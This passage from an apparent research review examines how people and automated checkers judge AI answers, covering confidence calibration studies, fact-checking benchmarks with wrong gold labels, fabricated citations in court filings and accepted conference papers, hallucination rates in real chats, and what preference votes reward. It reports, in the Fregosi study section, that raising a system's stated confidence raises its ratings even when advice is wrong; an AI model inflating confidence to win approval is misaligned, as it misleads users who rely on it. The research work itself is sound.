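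*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) compared calibrated and badly calibrated systems. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and stated confidence. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. One group saw reasonable confidence scores throughout. In the overconfident version, questions 11 to 15 had wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%. In the underconfident version, the same questions had right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%.

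After the misleading questions, participants earned an average of 4.0 cents per question in the overconfident version and 4.2 cents in the underconfident one, compared with 5.2 cents in the group that saw neither. Overconfidence lowered bets considerably more than underconfidence did, but the two reduced earnings by similar amounts.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet on the last 20 questions | Judgments correct on the last 20 questions | Earnings from question 19 onwards |
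|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

People who saw the system make five confident errors eventually judged its answers almost as well as people who had seen none, but they still bet less.

The design makes it hard to say how much of this was a reaction to overconfidence rather than to the errors themselves, because the overconfident system also made more mistakes and no group saw five wrong answers with low confidence. Bets are also an imperfect measure of trust, since someone could bet heavily that the system was wrong.

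Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, come closer to measuring what raises a system's ratings. They had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI system whose confidence scores were sometimes well calibrated and sometimes not. Good calibration improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 20%. People rated the system as more useful when it was well calibrated, but also when its confidence was high, and they were more likely to accept confident advice even when it was wrong. A developer could therefore raise this rating by improving calibration or, much more easily, by just raising confidence.

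Helping people recognize bad calibration doesn't necessarily lead them to use a system well. In the second experiment of *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants had help judging whether an AI system's confidence scores could be trusted. Most recognized overconfidence and underconfidence, and they trusted both kinds of score less than calibrated ones. They also trusted the system's predictions less and neglected advice that would have helped them. Participants in *Learning to Trust* corrected for misleading confidence, but their only task was to predict whether the AI was right.

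Financial incentives have had mixed effects. In one of the film-question experiments of Marcoccia and colleagues, payment for accuracy did not significantly increase people's use of "I don't know", with or without AI advice. Those participants were deciding whether to answer questions themselves and never rated an AI system that declined to answer. Money had a clearer effect on Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants. In an early version with real trivia questions, people looked up the answers to win more, and the researchers had to switch to questions about invented facts. The researchers treated this as misconduct, but a rater judging whether an answer is true should look it up.

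## Tests of fact-checkers and experts against known answers

Professional fact-checkers look things up, but a model's answer may contain a dozen separate claims, some of which no search can settle. Researchers have tested experts, crowdworkers and automated checkers by comparing their verdicts with gold labels, the answers treated as correct. In several of these tests, gold labels turned out to be wrong.

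### Checking an answer claim by claim

For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected answers from a pool of language models to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, with two answers per question. Another model then split the 170 answers into more than 1,900 single-proposition claims. It also replaced pronouns with names and restored missing context, because a fact-checker can't check "It became the capital in 1869" without knowing what "it" refers to.

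Three professional annotators then decided which claims could be checked, and set aside 9.1% as unevaluable. These included opinions, a model's remarks about itself, and relative terms with no standard of comparison. For example, under the annotation rules, "a large budget" for scholarships is unevaluable, but a claim that states the amount in yen can be checked.

For each claim, the researchers ran a web search and kept up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. They left out fact-checking sites because annotators might have copied the verdicts. The annotators then labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Each label applied as of a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. Each judgment took about three minutes, and the three judgments on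 a claim together cost about $7.50.

When the researchers combined the three annotators' verdicts, one who found evidence overrode two who found none. This makes sense when a single page can settle a question, but it also lets one person's misreading override two colleagues. Of all the claims, 48.6% were labeled supported, 13.1% refuted and 29.2% lacking enough information. The models' error rate is therefore 21% if the claims lacking enough information are left out and 47% if they count as errors.

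Two more annotators rejudged 50 of the claims to test the labels, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators received the passage that the original ones had relied on, so the agreement shows that people interpret a passage in the same way, not that they would have found the same passage.

### One sentence, several verdicts

The Factcheck-Bench dataset labels as true the claim that the convenience store chain Lawson was first established in 1975. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim in *DeepFact* and judged it false. The Japanese company dates from 1975, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939.

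Other teams would handle the sentence differently. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, a test of AI answers about the news, tell their raters to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it, and true in all other cases. Applied to the four claims in the sentence, the three sets of rules give roughly these verdicts:

| Claim | Niwa and colleagues | Wilde and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
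|---|---|---|---|
| Lawson runs convenience stores | supported | true | supported |
| It is popular | unevaluable | too vague to include | opinion, no verdict |
| It was first established in 1975 | supported or refuted, by majority vote | true | unsupported |
| Its founders made a private agreement | not enough information | true | inconclusive, counted as unsupported |

Huang and colleagues also judge a whole sentence by its worst part, so they would reject all of it, while Wilde and colleagues would find nothing false in it. The more lenient rule avoids penalizing a model over facts that reasonable people dispute, but it also lets many fabricated claims pass.

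An empty search can even lead to opposite verdicts under the same rules. Niwa and colleagues' annotators mark a claim about a private agreement as lacking enough information if they find no trace of the agreement, but they mark a claim that there has been no official announcement as supported if they find no trace of one.

Raters who follow the same rules also disagree. For *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators judged 958 scientific claims. Their agreement on which claims were worth checking was highest in the physical sciences and mathematics, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.43. Their agreement on which claims were factual was highest in the life sciences, at 0.57. In a study by Wilde and colleagues, experts agreed more closely when they classified the sources cited in AI answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa, was 0.83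 for the type of source and 0.69 for whether a news outlet was under state control.

Partly supported claims are especially hard to rate because raters must decide how much exaggeration to tolerate. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had rated as supported. The researchers think the model applied their "overstated" category more strictly than the annotator did in borderline cases.

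### Experts and planted errors

Huang and colleagues studied "deep research" tools, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They tested specialists with far more expertise than most raters have. These were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, who had each published at least one first-author paper in the area they would check.

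Each specialist wrote six research questions, received reports that answered them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The main test set had 15 reports, which implies only five specialists. The researchers selected about 40 sentences per report for importance and risk of error, and the specialists judged them. They earned about $30 an hour and knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test.

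The hidden test consisted of 143 claims mixed in with the rest. The researchers had created 120 of them by altering real sentences from the reports to make them false. They based the alterations on mistakes they had seen deep research tools make:

| Type of planted error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The claim cites the wrong source or an invented one | Two papers on antibiotic resistance swap places, so each gets credit for the other's finding |
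| Analysis | The claim misreads or miscombines the evidence | One resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells becomes one per 300 |
| Generalization | The claim goes further than the evidence | One of several factors linked to better listening scores becomes the "primary factor" |

The remaining hidden claims were narrow, cited statements that the researchers had confirmed.

Specialists working alone correctly judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). Huang and colleagues conclude that a single round of expert labeling is too unreliable to serve as a gold standard for such reports.

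That figure needs care because most of the claims in the test were false. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, or 80% at the ratio the researchers say they used, one supported claim to four unsupported ones. The specialists did worse than this, but they didn't know the ratio. Only 27% of the claims the researchers hadn't altered were unsupported, so the specialists had good reason to expect most claims to be true.

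The combined score covers both true and false claims, so it gives only a range for how many planted errors the specialists caught. If they accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87, or 73%. They therefore missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors.

The specialists' accuracy on an ordinary report could be much higher than 60.8%. If 27% of the report's claims were unsupported, specialists who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would be right 87% of the time. If they instead judged 61% of each kind correctly, their accuracy would be 61%. The hidden test can't show which case is closer to reality. For the same reason, comparing 60.8% with scores from other mixes of claims, such as the 75.1% baseline for Google DeepMind's raters, makes little sense.

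Even so, missing at least a quarter of the planted errors is a poor result for motivated specialists checking reports on their own questions. Faulty test claims don't explain it, because when the researchers revealed how they had made the hidden claims, about a month after the main work, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. The specialists could recognize the errors once somebody pointed them out, but they had trouble finding them among hundreds of technical statements.

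### Judging disputes instead of labeling alone

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An AI checker judged the same claims, and where it disagreed with a specialist, it gave its own verdict with reasons and evidence. The specialist compared the two cases and decided whether to change the label. The researchers warned the specialists that both sides made mistakes, and didn't tell them how good the AI was. They repeated the procedure with two stronger checkers, making four rounds including the first, which had no AI.

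| Round | AI checker | Correct on hidden claims | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | none | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 5.7% |

The final score of 90.9% is only seven points above the score for always answering "unsupported". But to reach it, the specialists must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors (89%), compared with at most 73% when they worked alone. They therefore got better at detecting errors, regardless of how their accuracy on the true claims changed.

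The specialists were selective about when they deferred to the AI. In the first audit, they switched on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and kept their verdict on 19 of the 23 where they had been right and the AI was wrong. The combination was more accurate than either the specialists alone or the AI alone, which was right about 73% of the time. Both were wrong on the other 16 claims, and none of these labels improved, because there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

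No group reviewed its labels again without an AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from a second look. The specialists also saw the same claims several times. The AI's evidence probably still helped a good deal, because the largest improvement came in about a third of the time the first round took, and specialists who are given a specific objection to judge don't have to search for one.

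### Automated checkers and crowdworkers

Claims that automated checkers can outdo people go back at least to 2024, when Jerry Wei and colleagues published *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their checker, SAFE, splits an answer into individual facts and uses a series of Google searches to check whether each one is supported. On about 16,000 facts that people had already labeled, SAFE's label matched the human one 72% of the time. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE correct in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human labels.

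If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was right and the human label wrong for about 21% of all facts. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair to the raters, because their labels came from the FActScore project, which checked biographies against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. Raters who followed their instructions would be counted as wrong about a fact that was missing from Wikipedia but appeared elsewhere. The researchers also didn't re-examine the 72% of facts on which SAFE and the raters agreed, and both may have been wrong about some of them.

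People judge claims much more accurately when they can search. In *CANDY* (2025), groups of people with different levels of education judged 140 Chinese claims, some of them misinformation. On claims from before November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, the groups scored between 58% and 73% unaided and between 69% and 86% with the search engine Baidu. GPT-4o alone scored 78%. On later claims, GPT-4o scored 71%, lower than every group with a search engine. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it had no search tool in this comparison.

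SAFE did badly on the deep research reports. Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 on their finished benchmark, and it judged 55.9% of the sentences correctly. Roughly 59% of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have scored slightly better. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported sentences, partly because short search results seldom contain the evidence for a technical claim.

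The scoring rule also put SAFE at a disadvantage, because the researchers counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any claim in it. A checker that correctly accepts 90% of true claims would accept every claim in a true five-claim sentence only 59% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, summarizes whole documents and then runs follow-up queries about the details. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. That is a large improvement, but the specialists settled the benchmark's labels after reading arguments from these same two versions, which probably gave the checker some advantage.

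A checker's score also depends on whether it has to find the evidence itself. Niwa and colleagues tested six models using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms and gives each label equal weight. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when they were given the passage that settled a claim, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find it among as many as ten web pages. Testing them only with the passage supplied would have hidden much of the difference between them.

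Some AI checkers marked many more claims as supported when they could see the rest of the answer. One small Japanese model, LLM-jp-4, marked 54% of claims as supported when it saw only the claim and the relevant passage. When it also saw the question and the full answer, it marked 93% as supported, despite instructions to judge the claim alone. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected. Niwa and colleagues didn't test whether people react the same way, and their annotators read the full answer before labeling each claim.

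All six models were also 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. Supporting details made up about two-thirds of the claims, so a checker could get a good overall score while often misjudging the part of the answer the user needs most.

### How often human labels are wrong

Human raters sometimes mark errors that aren't there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task to mark errors in AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The researchers then reviewed 108 of the marks and judged that only 49 (45%) were correct. Another 4 were partly correct, 31 were wrong, and 7 were impossible to decide. In the other 17, the crowdworkers had found a real problem but put it in the wrong category. About two-thirds of the marks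 were therefore on real problems.

The researchers judged 49.5% of the language models' marks to be correct, but that sample also included a harder task, detecting propaganda. The figures don't show that the models were better than the crowdworkers, and they don't cover errors that nobody marked.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, looked for such missed errors in DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained why news summaries didn't match their source articles. The researchers rewrote the explanations as a list of 1,627 separate errors. They then had a language model suggest more, and people reviewed each suggestion, which raised the total by 31%, to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto labeled as consistent with their sources, 128 contained at least one error. The researchers discarded 181 other examples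 because they couldn't decide whether the suggested errors were real.

DeFacto was designed to study how feedback improves summaries, and an incomplete list of errors is good enough for that. The incompleteness is a problem only when someone uses the list to score a checker. The second pass probably missed some errors too, because people reviewed only what the model had suggested.

Other datasets have similar problems. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) re-examined 160 examples from each of four datasets and found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of them. One text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016 but was labeled as not supporting the statement "She is the nominee in 2016". When language models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the researchers agreed with them over two-thirds of the time.

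In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) combined examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They removed about 42% because the statements were ambiguous or unverifiable. Of the 1,749 that remained, 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% had no clear answer. In one unclear case, the verdict depended on whether the reader knew that the Red Devils are Manchester United. Others depended on rounding or on words with more than one meaning. When pairs of researchers reviewed the 344 most suspicious examples, spending about four minutes on each, their first judgments matched only 52.4% of the time.

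According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), wrong labels in GSM8K, a set of math problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, also reappear in later benchmarks that reuse those datasets. Such errors may average out over many training examples, according to the paper. In a benchmark, however, each wrong label counts against any model that gets the question right.

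### When a better checker gets a worse score

SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, labels "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true, based on a study that found no convincing link between common variants of the CHEK2 gene and the disease. But Huang and colleagues point out that a rare variant does raise the risk, so a checker that correctly rejects the claim is marked wrong.

Enough cases like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose human labelers judged 100 claims and got 10 wrong. A perfect checker matches the labels on 90 claims and scores 90%. A weaker checker makes 8 mistakes, all on claims that the labelers also got wrong. It matches the labels on those 8 and on the 90 correct ones, so it scores 98%. Once checkers are about as accurate as the labelers, the score increasingly measures whether they make the same mistakes as the labelers.

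The errors missing from DeFacto would have a similar effect. A perfect checker would report all 2,131 known errors, but scoring it against the original 1,627 would count the other 504 as false alarms. Its precision, the share of reported errors that count as real, would be 76%, while a checker that missed only the 504 errors the human labelers missed would score 100%.

When Seo and colleagues ranked nine checkers on the original labels, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, came second. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, it dropped to fifth, behind three larger models it had previously beaten, including OpenAI's o1. On the ambiguous examples alone, MiniCheck matched the original labels far more often than o1 did, which suggests that its original rank depended partly on debatable labels.

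However, the correction may have favored the larger models. The researchers reviewed an example only if at least one of four language models gave it a different label from the original. They left those four out of the ranking, but two came from OpenAI, as did o1, and related models probably differ from the original labels on many of the same examples.

A similar bias affects most attempts to show that a checker is better than its score. DeepFact-Eval matched the labels on 84.6% of the SciFact claims Huang and colleagues tested and 82.0% of those from Factcheck-Bench. After they re-examined the disagreements, their estimates of its accuracy rose to 94.7% and 93.0%. Some of the original labels were clearly wrong, but reviewing only disagreements can only raise a checker's score, because it misses claims that the checker and the label both got wrong. A fair estimate would also require rechecking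 a random sample of the claims on which the checker and the label agree.

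## Fabricated sources and errors that readers missed in actual use

Most errors that readers miss in ordinary use are never discovered, because nobody keeps a list of which statements are false. Invented references are an exception, because anyone can check, even years later, whether a cited court decision or paper exists. Courts and researchers have found thousands of these references in texts that someone should have checked.

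### Court filings

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two of the lawyers in 2023, observing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

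Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started the database in April 2025 and finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Most entries involve invented citations, but Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher who writes for Stanford, notes that others involve false quotations from real cases.

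Lawyers are responsible for the sources in the documents they sign, but most people in the database represented themselves. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. So in about two in five American cases, checking the sources was part of someone's job. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 British entries, some only suspected. Self-represented litigants account for 64% of them, and lawyers or law-firm teams for 18%. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors.

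The entries also rarely show whether a lawyer read a citation and believed it or never looked at it. In *Mata*, the court found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and referred to "acts of conscious avoidance", which is a different failing from misjudging a plausible citation.

The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the drop mainly to better AI models, but delays in finding decisions probably explain part of it. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of these were cases from earlier quarters, since only 117 entries belong to the fourth.

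Charlotin also told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That may be true, given how many documents people file in court, but the database can't confirm it because it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed and ignored.

### Papers that passed peer review

In court, the other side has a reason to look for false citations. Peer reviewers at AI conferences are usually volunteers whose main task is to judge the research, and they gain little by checking the references. Three groups have checked the reference lists of papers that reviewers had already accepted.

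GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper, according to Shmatko, Adam and colleagues in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. The software flagged references it couldn't find online, and people then confirmed 100 fabrications in 51 papers (53 according to the heading of the company's table). One paper contained 13 of the fabrications. Some of the 100 were real papers cited with invented authors.

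In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. They compared the titles of about 742,000 references with databases, then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with at least one unmatched reference. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on 2.2 million references from eight conferences on AI and computer security.

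| Study | Papers examined | Papers with an invented or untraceable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 (NeurIPS 2025) | 51 (1.1%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 (2024–2025) | 295 (1.7%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 (2020–2025) | 486 (0.9%) |

The problem grew quickly in 2025. Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, and the share reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference they covered. But not every untraceable reference comes from an AI model. Xu and colleagues found one in a 2022 paper, before ChatGPT was in wide use. The share of papers with some invalid reference, including badly garbled titles, averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

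These counts are probably too low. Sakai and colleagues looked only at references that mentioned their field's conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Counts from automated checks without human confirmation are probably too high. Sakai and colleagues checked 2,950 papers by hand and confirmed a fabrication in only 295. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects the same team's earlier audit, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The new version no longer treats an unanswered database query as evidence that a work doesn't exist.

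Readers needed no expertise to spot some of the NeurIPS fabrications. Two references listed "Firstname Lastname" as an author, another listed "AnotherAuthor Zhang", and three had identification numbers ending in "XXXX". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) concludes that checking citations isn't part of a reviewer's usual work at such conferences. Authors may have added some of these references after the review, but reviewers' accounts support the conclusion. Of the 30 reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 23 said they didn't check references thoroughly. When the researchers asked all 94 respondents who was mainly responsible for accurate citations, 91.5% named the authors and 3.2% named the reviewers.

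In the same survey, 24 of the 30 reviewers said they had never suspected an invented reference in a submission. This doesn't prove that they missed any. If 1.61% of papers contain an invalid reference, someone who has reviewed 20 papers has a 72% chance of never having received a paper with one.

### Why an easily checked error gets through

According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), invented references have the correct format, suit the context and are almost impossible to distinguish from real ones without a search. A search takes only a few minutes, but readers see nothing in the reference that would prompt one. Models often assemble these references from real parts. One NeurIPS paper credited "DeepFM", a real paper, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, real researchers who wrote a different paper. A reader who recognized the title and the names might find the reference reassuring.

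Checking also takes time for every reference, including the great majority that are real. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' collection has 39 references, so checking them all at two minutes each would take a reviewer 78 minutes and would usually find no fabricated ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that by August 2025, about 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were fabricated. At that rate, someone checking references at random would need to look up about 256 to find a fabricated one, which would take more than eight hours.

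People may also be less watchful for invented references because they are rare. Rare targets had this effect in the labeling experiment described earlier, and invented references are much rarer still. They also usually appear among real ones. About two-thirds of the affected papers that Sakai and colleagues found had only one or two suspicious references.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a published paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A reviewer who looked up three references at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one fabrication.

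Authors can catch these errors much more easily than reviewers can, because they know which references came from a model. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for computer science references, even the most reliable one invented about 14%. An author checking that model's suggestions would find a fake after looking up about seven, on average. Yet 17% of the AI users in the survey admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them.

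A quick search can also make a fake citation look real. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly presented at ACL in 2024. Such entries can appear once someone cites an invented paper, and other authors may then copy the reference. A careful reader therefore has to find the paper itself, which takes longer than finding its title in a database.

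### Hallucinations in ordinary conversations

Most model answers have no reference list, so researchers have to judge the content to find out how often ordinary answers are wrong. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) did this for 400 conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Each conversation had two questions and two answers, for 800 answers in total.

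In all, 251 answers (31.4%) were labeled as hallucinations, and 163 of the conversations contained at least one. The hallucination rate was 60% for math and number problems, 60% for dates and calendars, and 42% for AI and machine learning.

Their definition covers more than false statements that a model presents as fact. Of the 251 answers, 157 contradicted known facts, 9 contradicted themselves or the earlier conversation, and 85 failed to match the user's request. One of the 85 described what amphetamine is when the user had asked how to make it. Counting only the answers that contradicted known facts lowers the rate to just under 20%.

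Three annotators with computer science degrees independently labeled the first 200 conversations. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.591, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. One annotator then labeled the other 200 conversations alone.

The sample represents typical chats better than invented test questions do, but it isn't random. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, excluded topics dominated by stories or code, and chose the conversations closest to the center of each topic group. The models are also more than three years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The labels don't record whether the original users noticed the errors, so a user given a wrong date may have corrected it, ignored it or passed it on.

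### What users say they notice

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online in December 2024 and January 2025 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Most participants were in Germany and Switzerland, and 187 used language models. About 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. One of the unsure participants wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

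Of the participants who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Participants described answers that were inconsistent or contradicted common sense. These clues would help readers catch a clumsy error but not a plausible one, such as a wrong date or the errors planted in earlier experiments.

The survey made some participants doubt AI answers they had already received. It included an example of a hallucination, and one participant who hadn't known about the problem wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." Another worried about the many texts ChatGPT had summarized for them. Neither had identified a particular error, so their answers to a question about past hallucinations would depend on how much they knew about the problem as well as on what they had seen.

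Self-reports can't measure missed errors, because people can report only the errors they noticed. Many of the 18% who said they had never encountered a hallucination had probably missed some. Even if only one answer in 20 contained a false statement, someone who had read 100 answers would have less than a 1% chance of seeing none. But some participants used models mainly to shorten or rearrange their own writing, which gives a model fewer chances to invent facts and makes the user more likely to notice when it does.

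A high number of reported hallucinations is equally hard to interpret, because the person may use an unreliable model, ask difficult questions or check answers carefully. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. That suggests many people have few chances to discover an error, but the figure doesn't measure how many errors they accept.

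### Why these records give no detection rate

The court database lists fabrications that somebody caught, and the conference audits list those that remained in accepted papers after review. Both include only errors that someone eventually found, so neither shows what share of all errors readers noticed.

Sakai and colleagues compared accepted papers with submissions. In the 2025 review round linked to ACL, 30% of public submissions had at least one reference that failed the automated check, compared with 18% of the papers published at the conference. For EMNLP, the figures were 24% and 19%. Review therefore seems to remove some affected papers, though reviewers may have rejected them for other faults. Also, most flagged references turn out to be real, and fewer than one in five submissions were public.

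Zhao and colleagues looked for invented references without relying on readers to notice them. They tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real titles, took the failure rate before late 2022 as the normal level of error, and attributed the later increase to AI. They estimated that papers in four large collections would contain about 147,000 invented references in 2025 if the trend up to August continued.

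Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 79% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists and may reject the papers containing the rest for unrelated reasons. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85% of those references were still there. Journal reviewers, editors and authors had removed the other 15% or so, some perhaps during ordinary rewriting.

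This figure is the closest to a detection rate in these records, but it leaves out preprints that journals rejected, possibly because a reviewer spotted a fake source. It also covers only sources that don't exist, which are easier to detect than real sources that don't support the claim.

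## What preference data and public leaderboards reward

Preference ratings and public votes are by far the largest record of how people judge AI answers. Most raters don't explain their choices, so researchers compare thousands of winning and losing answers to work out whether hedges, citations, formatting or accuracy helped an answer win.

### Estimating what raters reward

The usual method adds features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that answer A beats answer B becomes

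P(A wins) = σ( s_A − s_B + Σₖ γₖΔₖ )

where s_A and s_B are scores for the models that wrote the answers, Δₖ is the difference between the answers in feature k, such as length, and γₖ is the weight of that feature. A computer finds the scores and weights that best predict the actual votes. A weight of 0.10 means that one more unit of the feature adds 0.10 to the log-odds of winning, which turns an even contest into a 52.5% chance.

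A feature's estimated weight depends on which other features are in the regression. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed more than 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. When the regression included only bold text, an answer with one standard deviation more of it than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% after adding headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% after also adding length and vocabulary, though the last figure comes from a slightly smaller set of votes. Answers with more bold text also tend to be longer and have more lists, so the estimate for bold text alone partly reflects those other features.

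Adding features to a regression doesn't help if an important one is missing, and in preference data the missing one is often accuracy. In the answers collected by Sadi and colleagues, 64% of the hedged ones and 40% of the unhedged ones were wrong. A hypothetical rater comparing a hedged answer with an unhedged one from this set always knows which are right, cares about nothing else, and picks at random when both are right or both are wrong. If errors in the two answers were independent, this rater would choose the unhedged answer about 62% of the time. A regression that left out accuracy would show a strong bias against hedging, even though the rater had none. To find out whether hedging itself loses votes, researchers would need an experiment that changes the wording and keeps the content the same.

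### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues looked for hedges in four datasets used to train an open reward model: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, OpenAI's feedback on summaries, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. They treat all four as human judgments, though the last one's name suggests that a program may have produced some of its texts or choices. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so raters chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge.

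Zhou and colleagues found that in direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative differences, but the preference is small either way. Plain texts beat hedged ones by 54.5% to 45.5% if the 9% is a gap in points, or by about 52.4% to 47.6% if it is a relative difference.

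Raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, and emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The three comparisons are not fully consistent. If plain texts beat emphatic ones by 9% and emphatic texts beat hedged ones by 8%, a Bradley-Terry model would put plain texts about 17% ahead of hedged ones, not the reported 9%. Chance or other differences between the texts must account for part of these figures. Zhou and colleagues also didn't control for whether a text was correct or whether its hedge was warranted, so raters may have been rejecting weak answers that happened to contain hedges.

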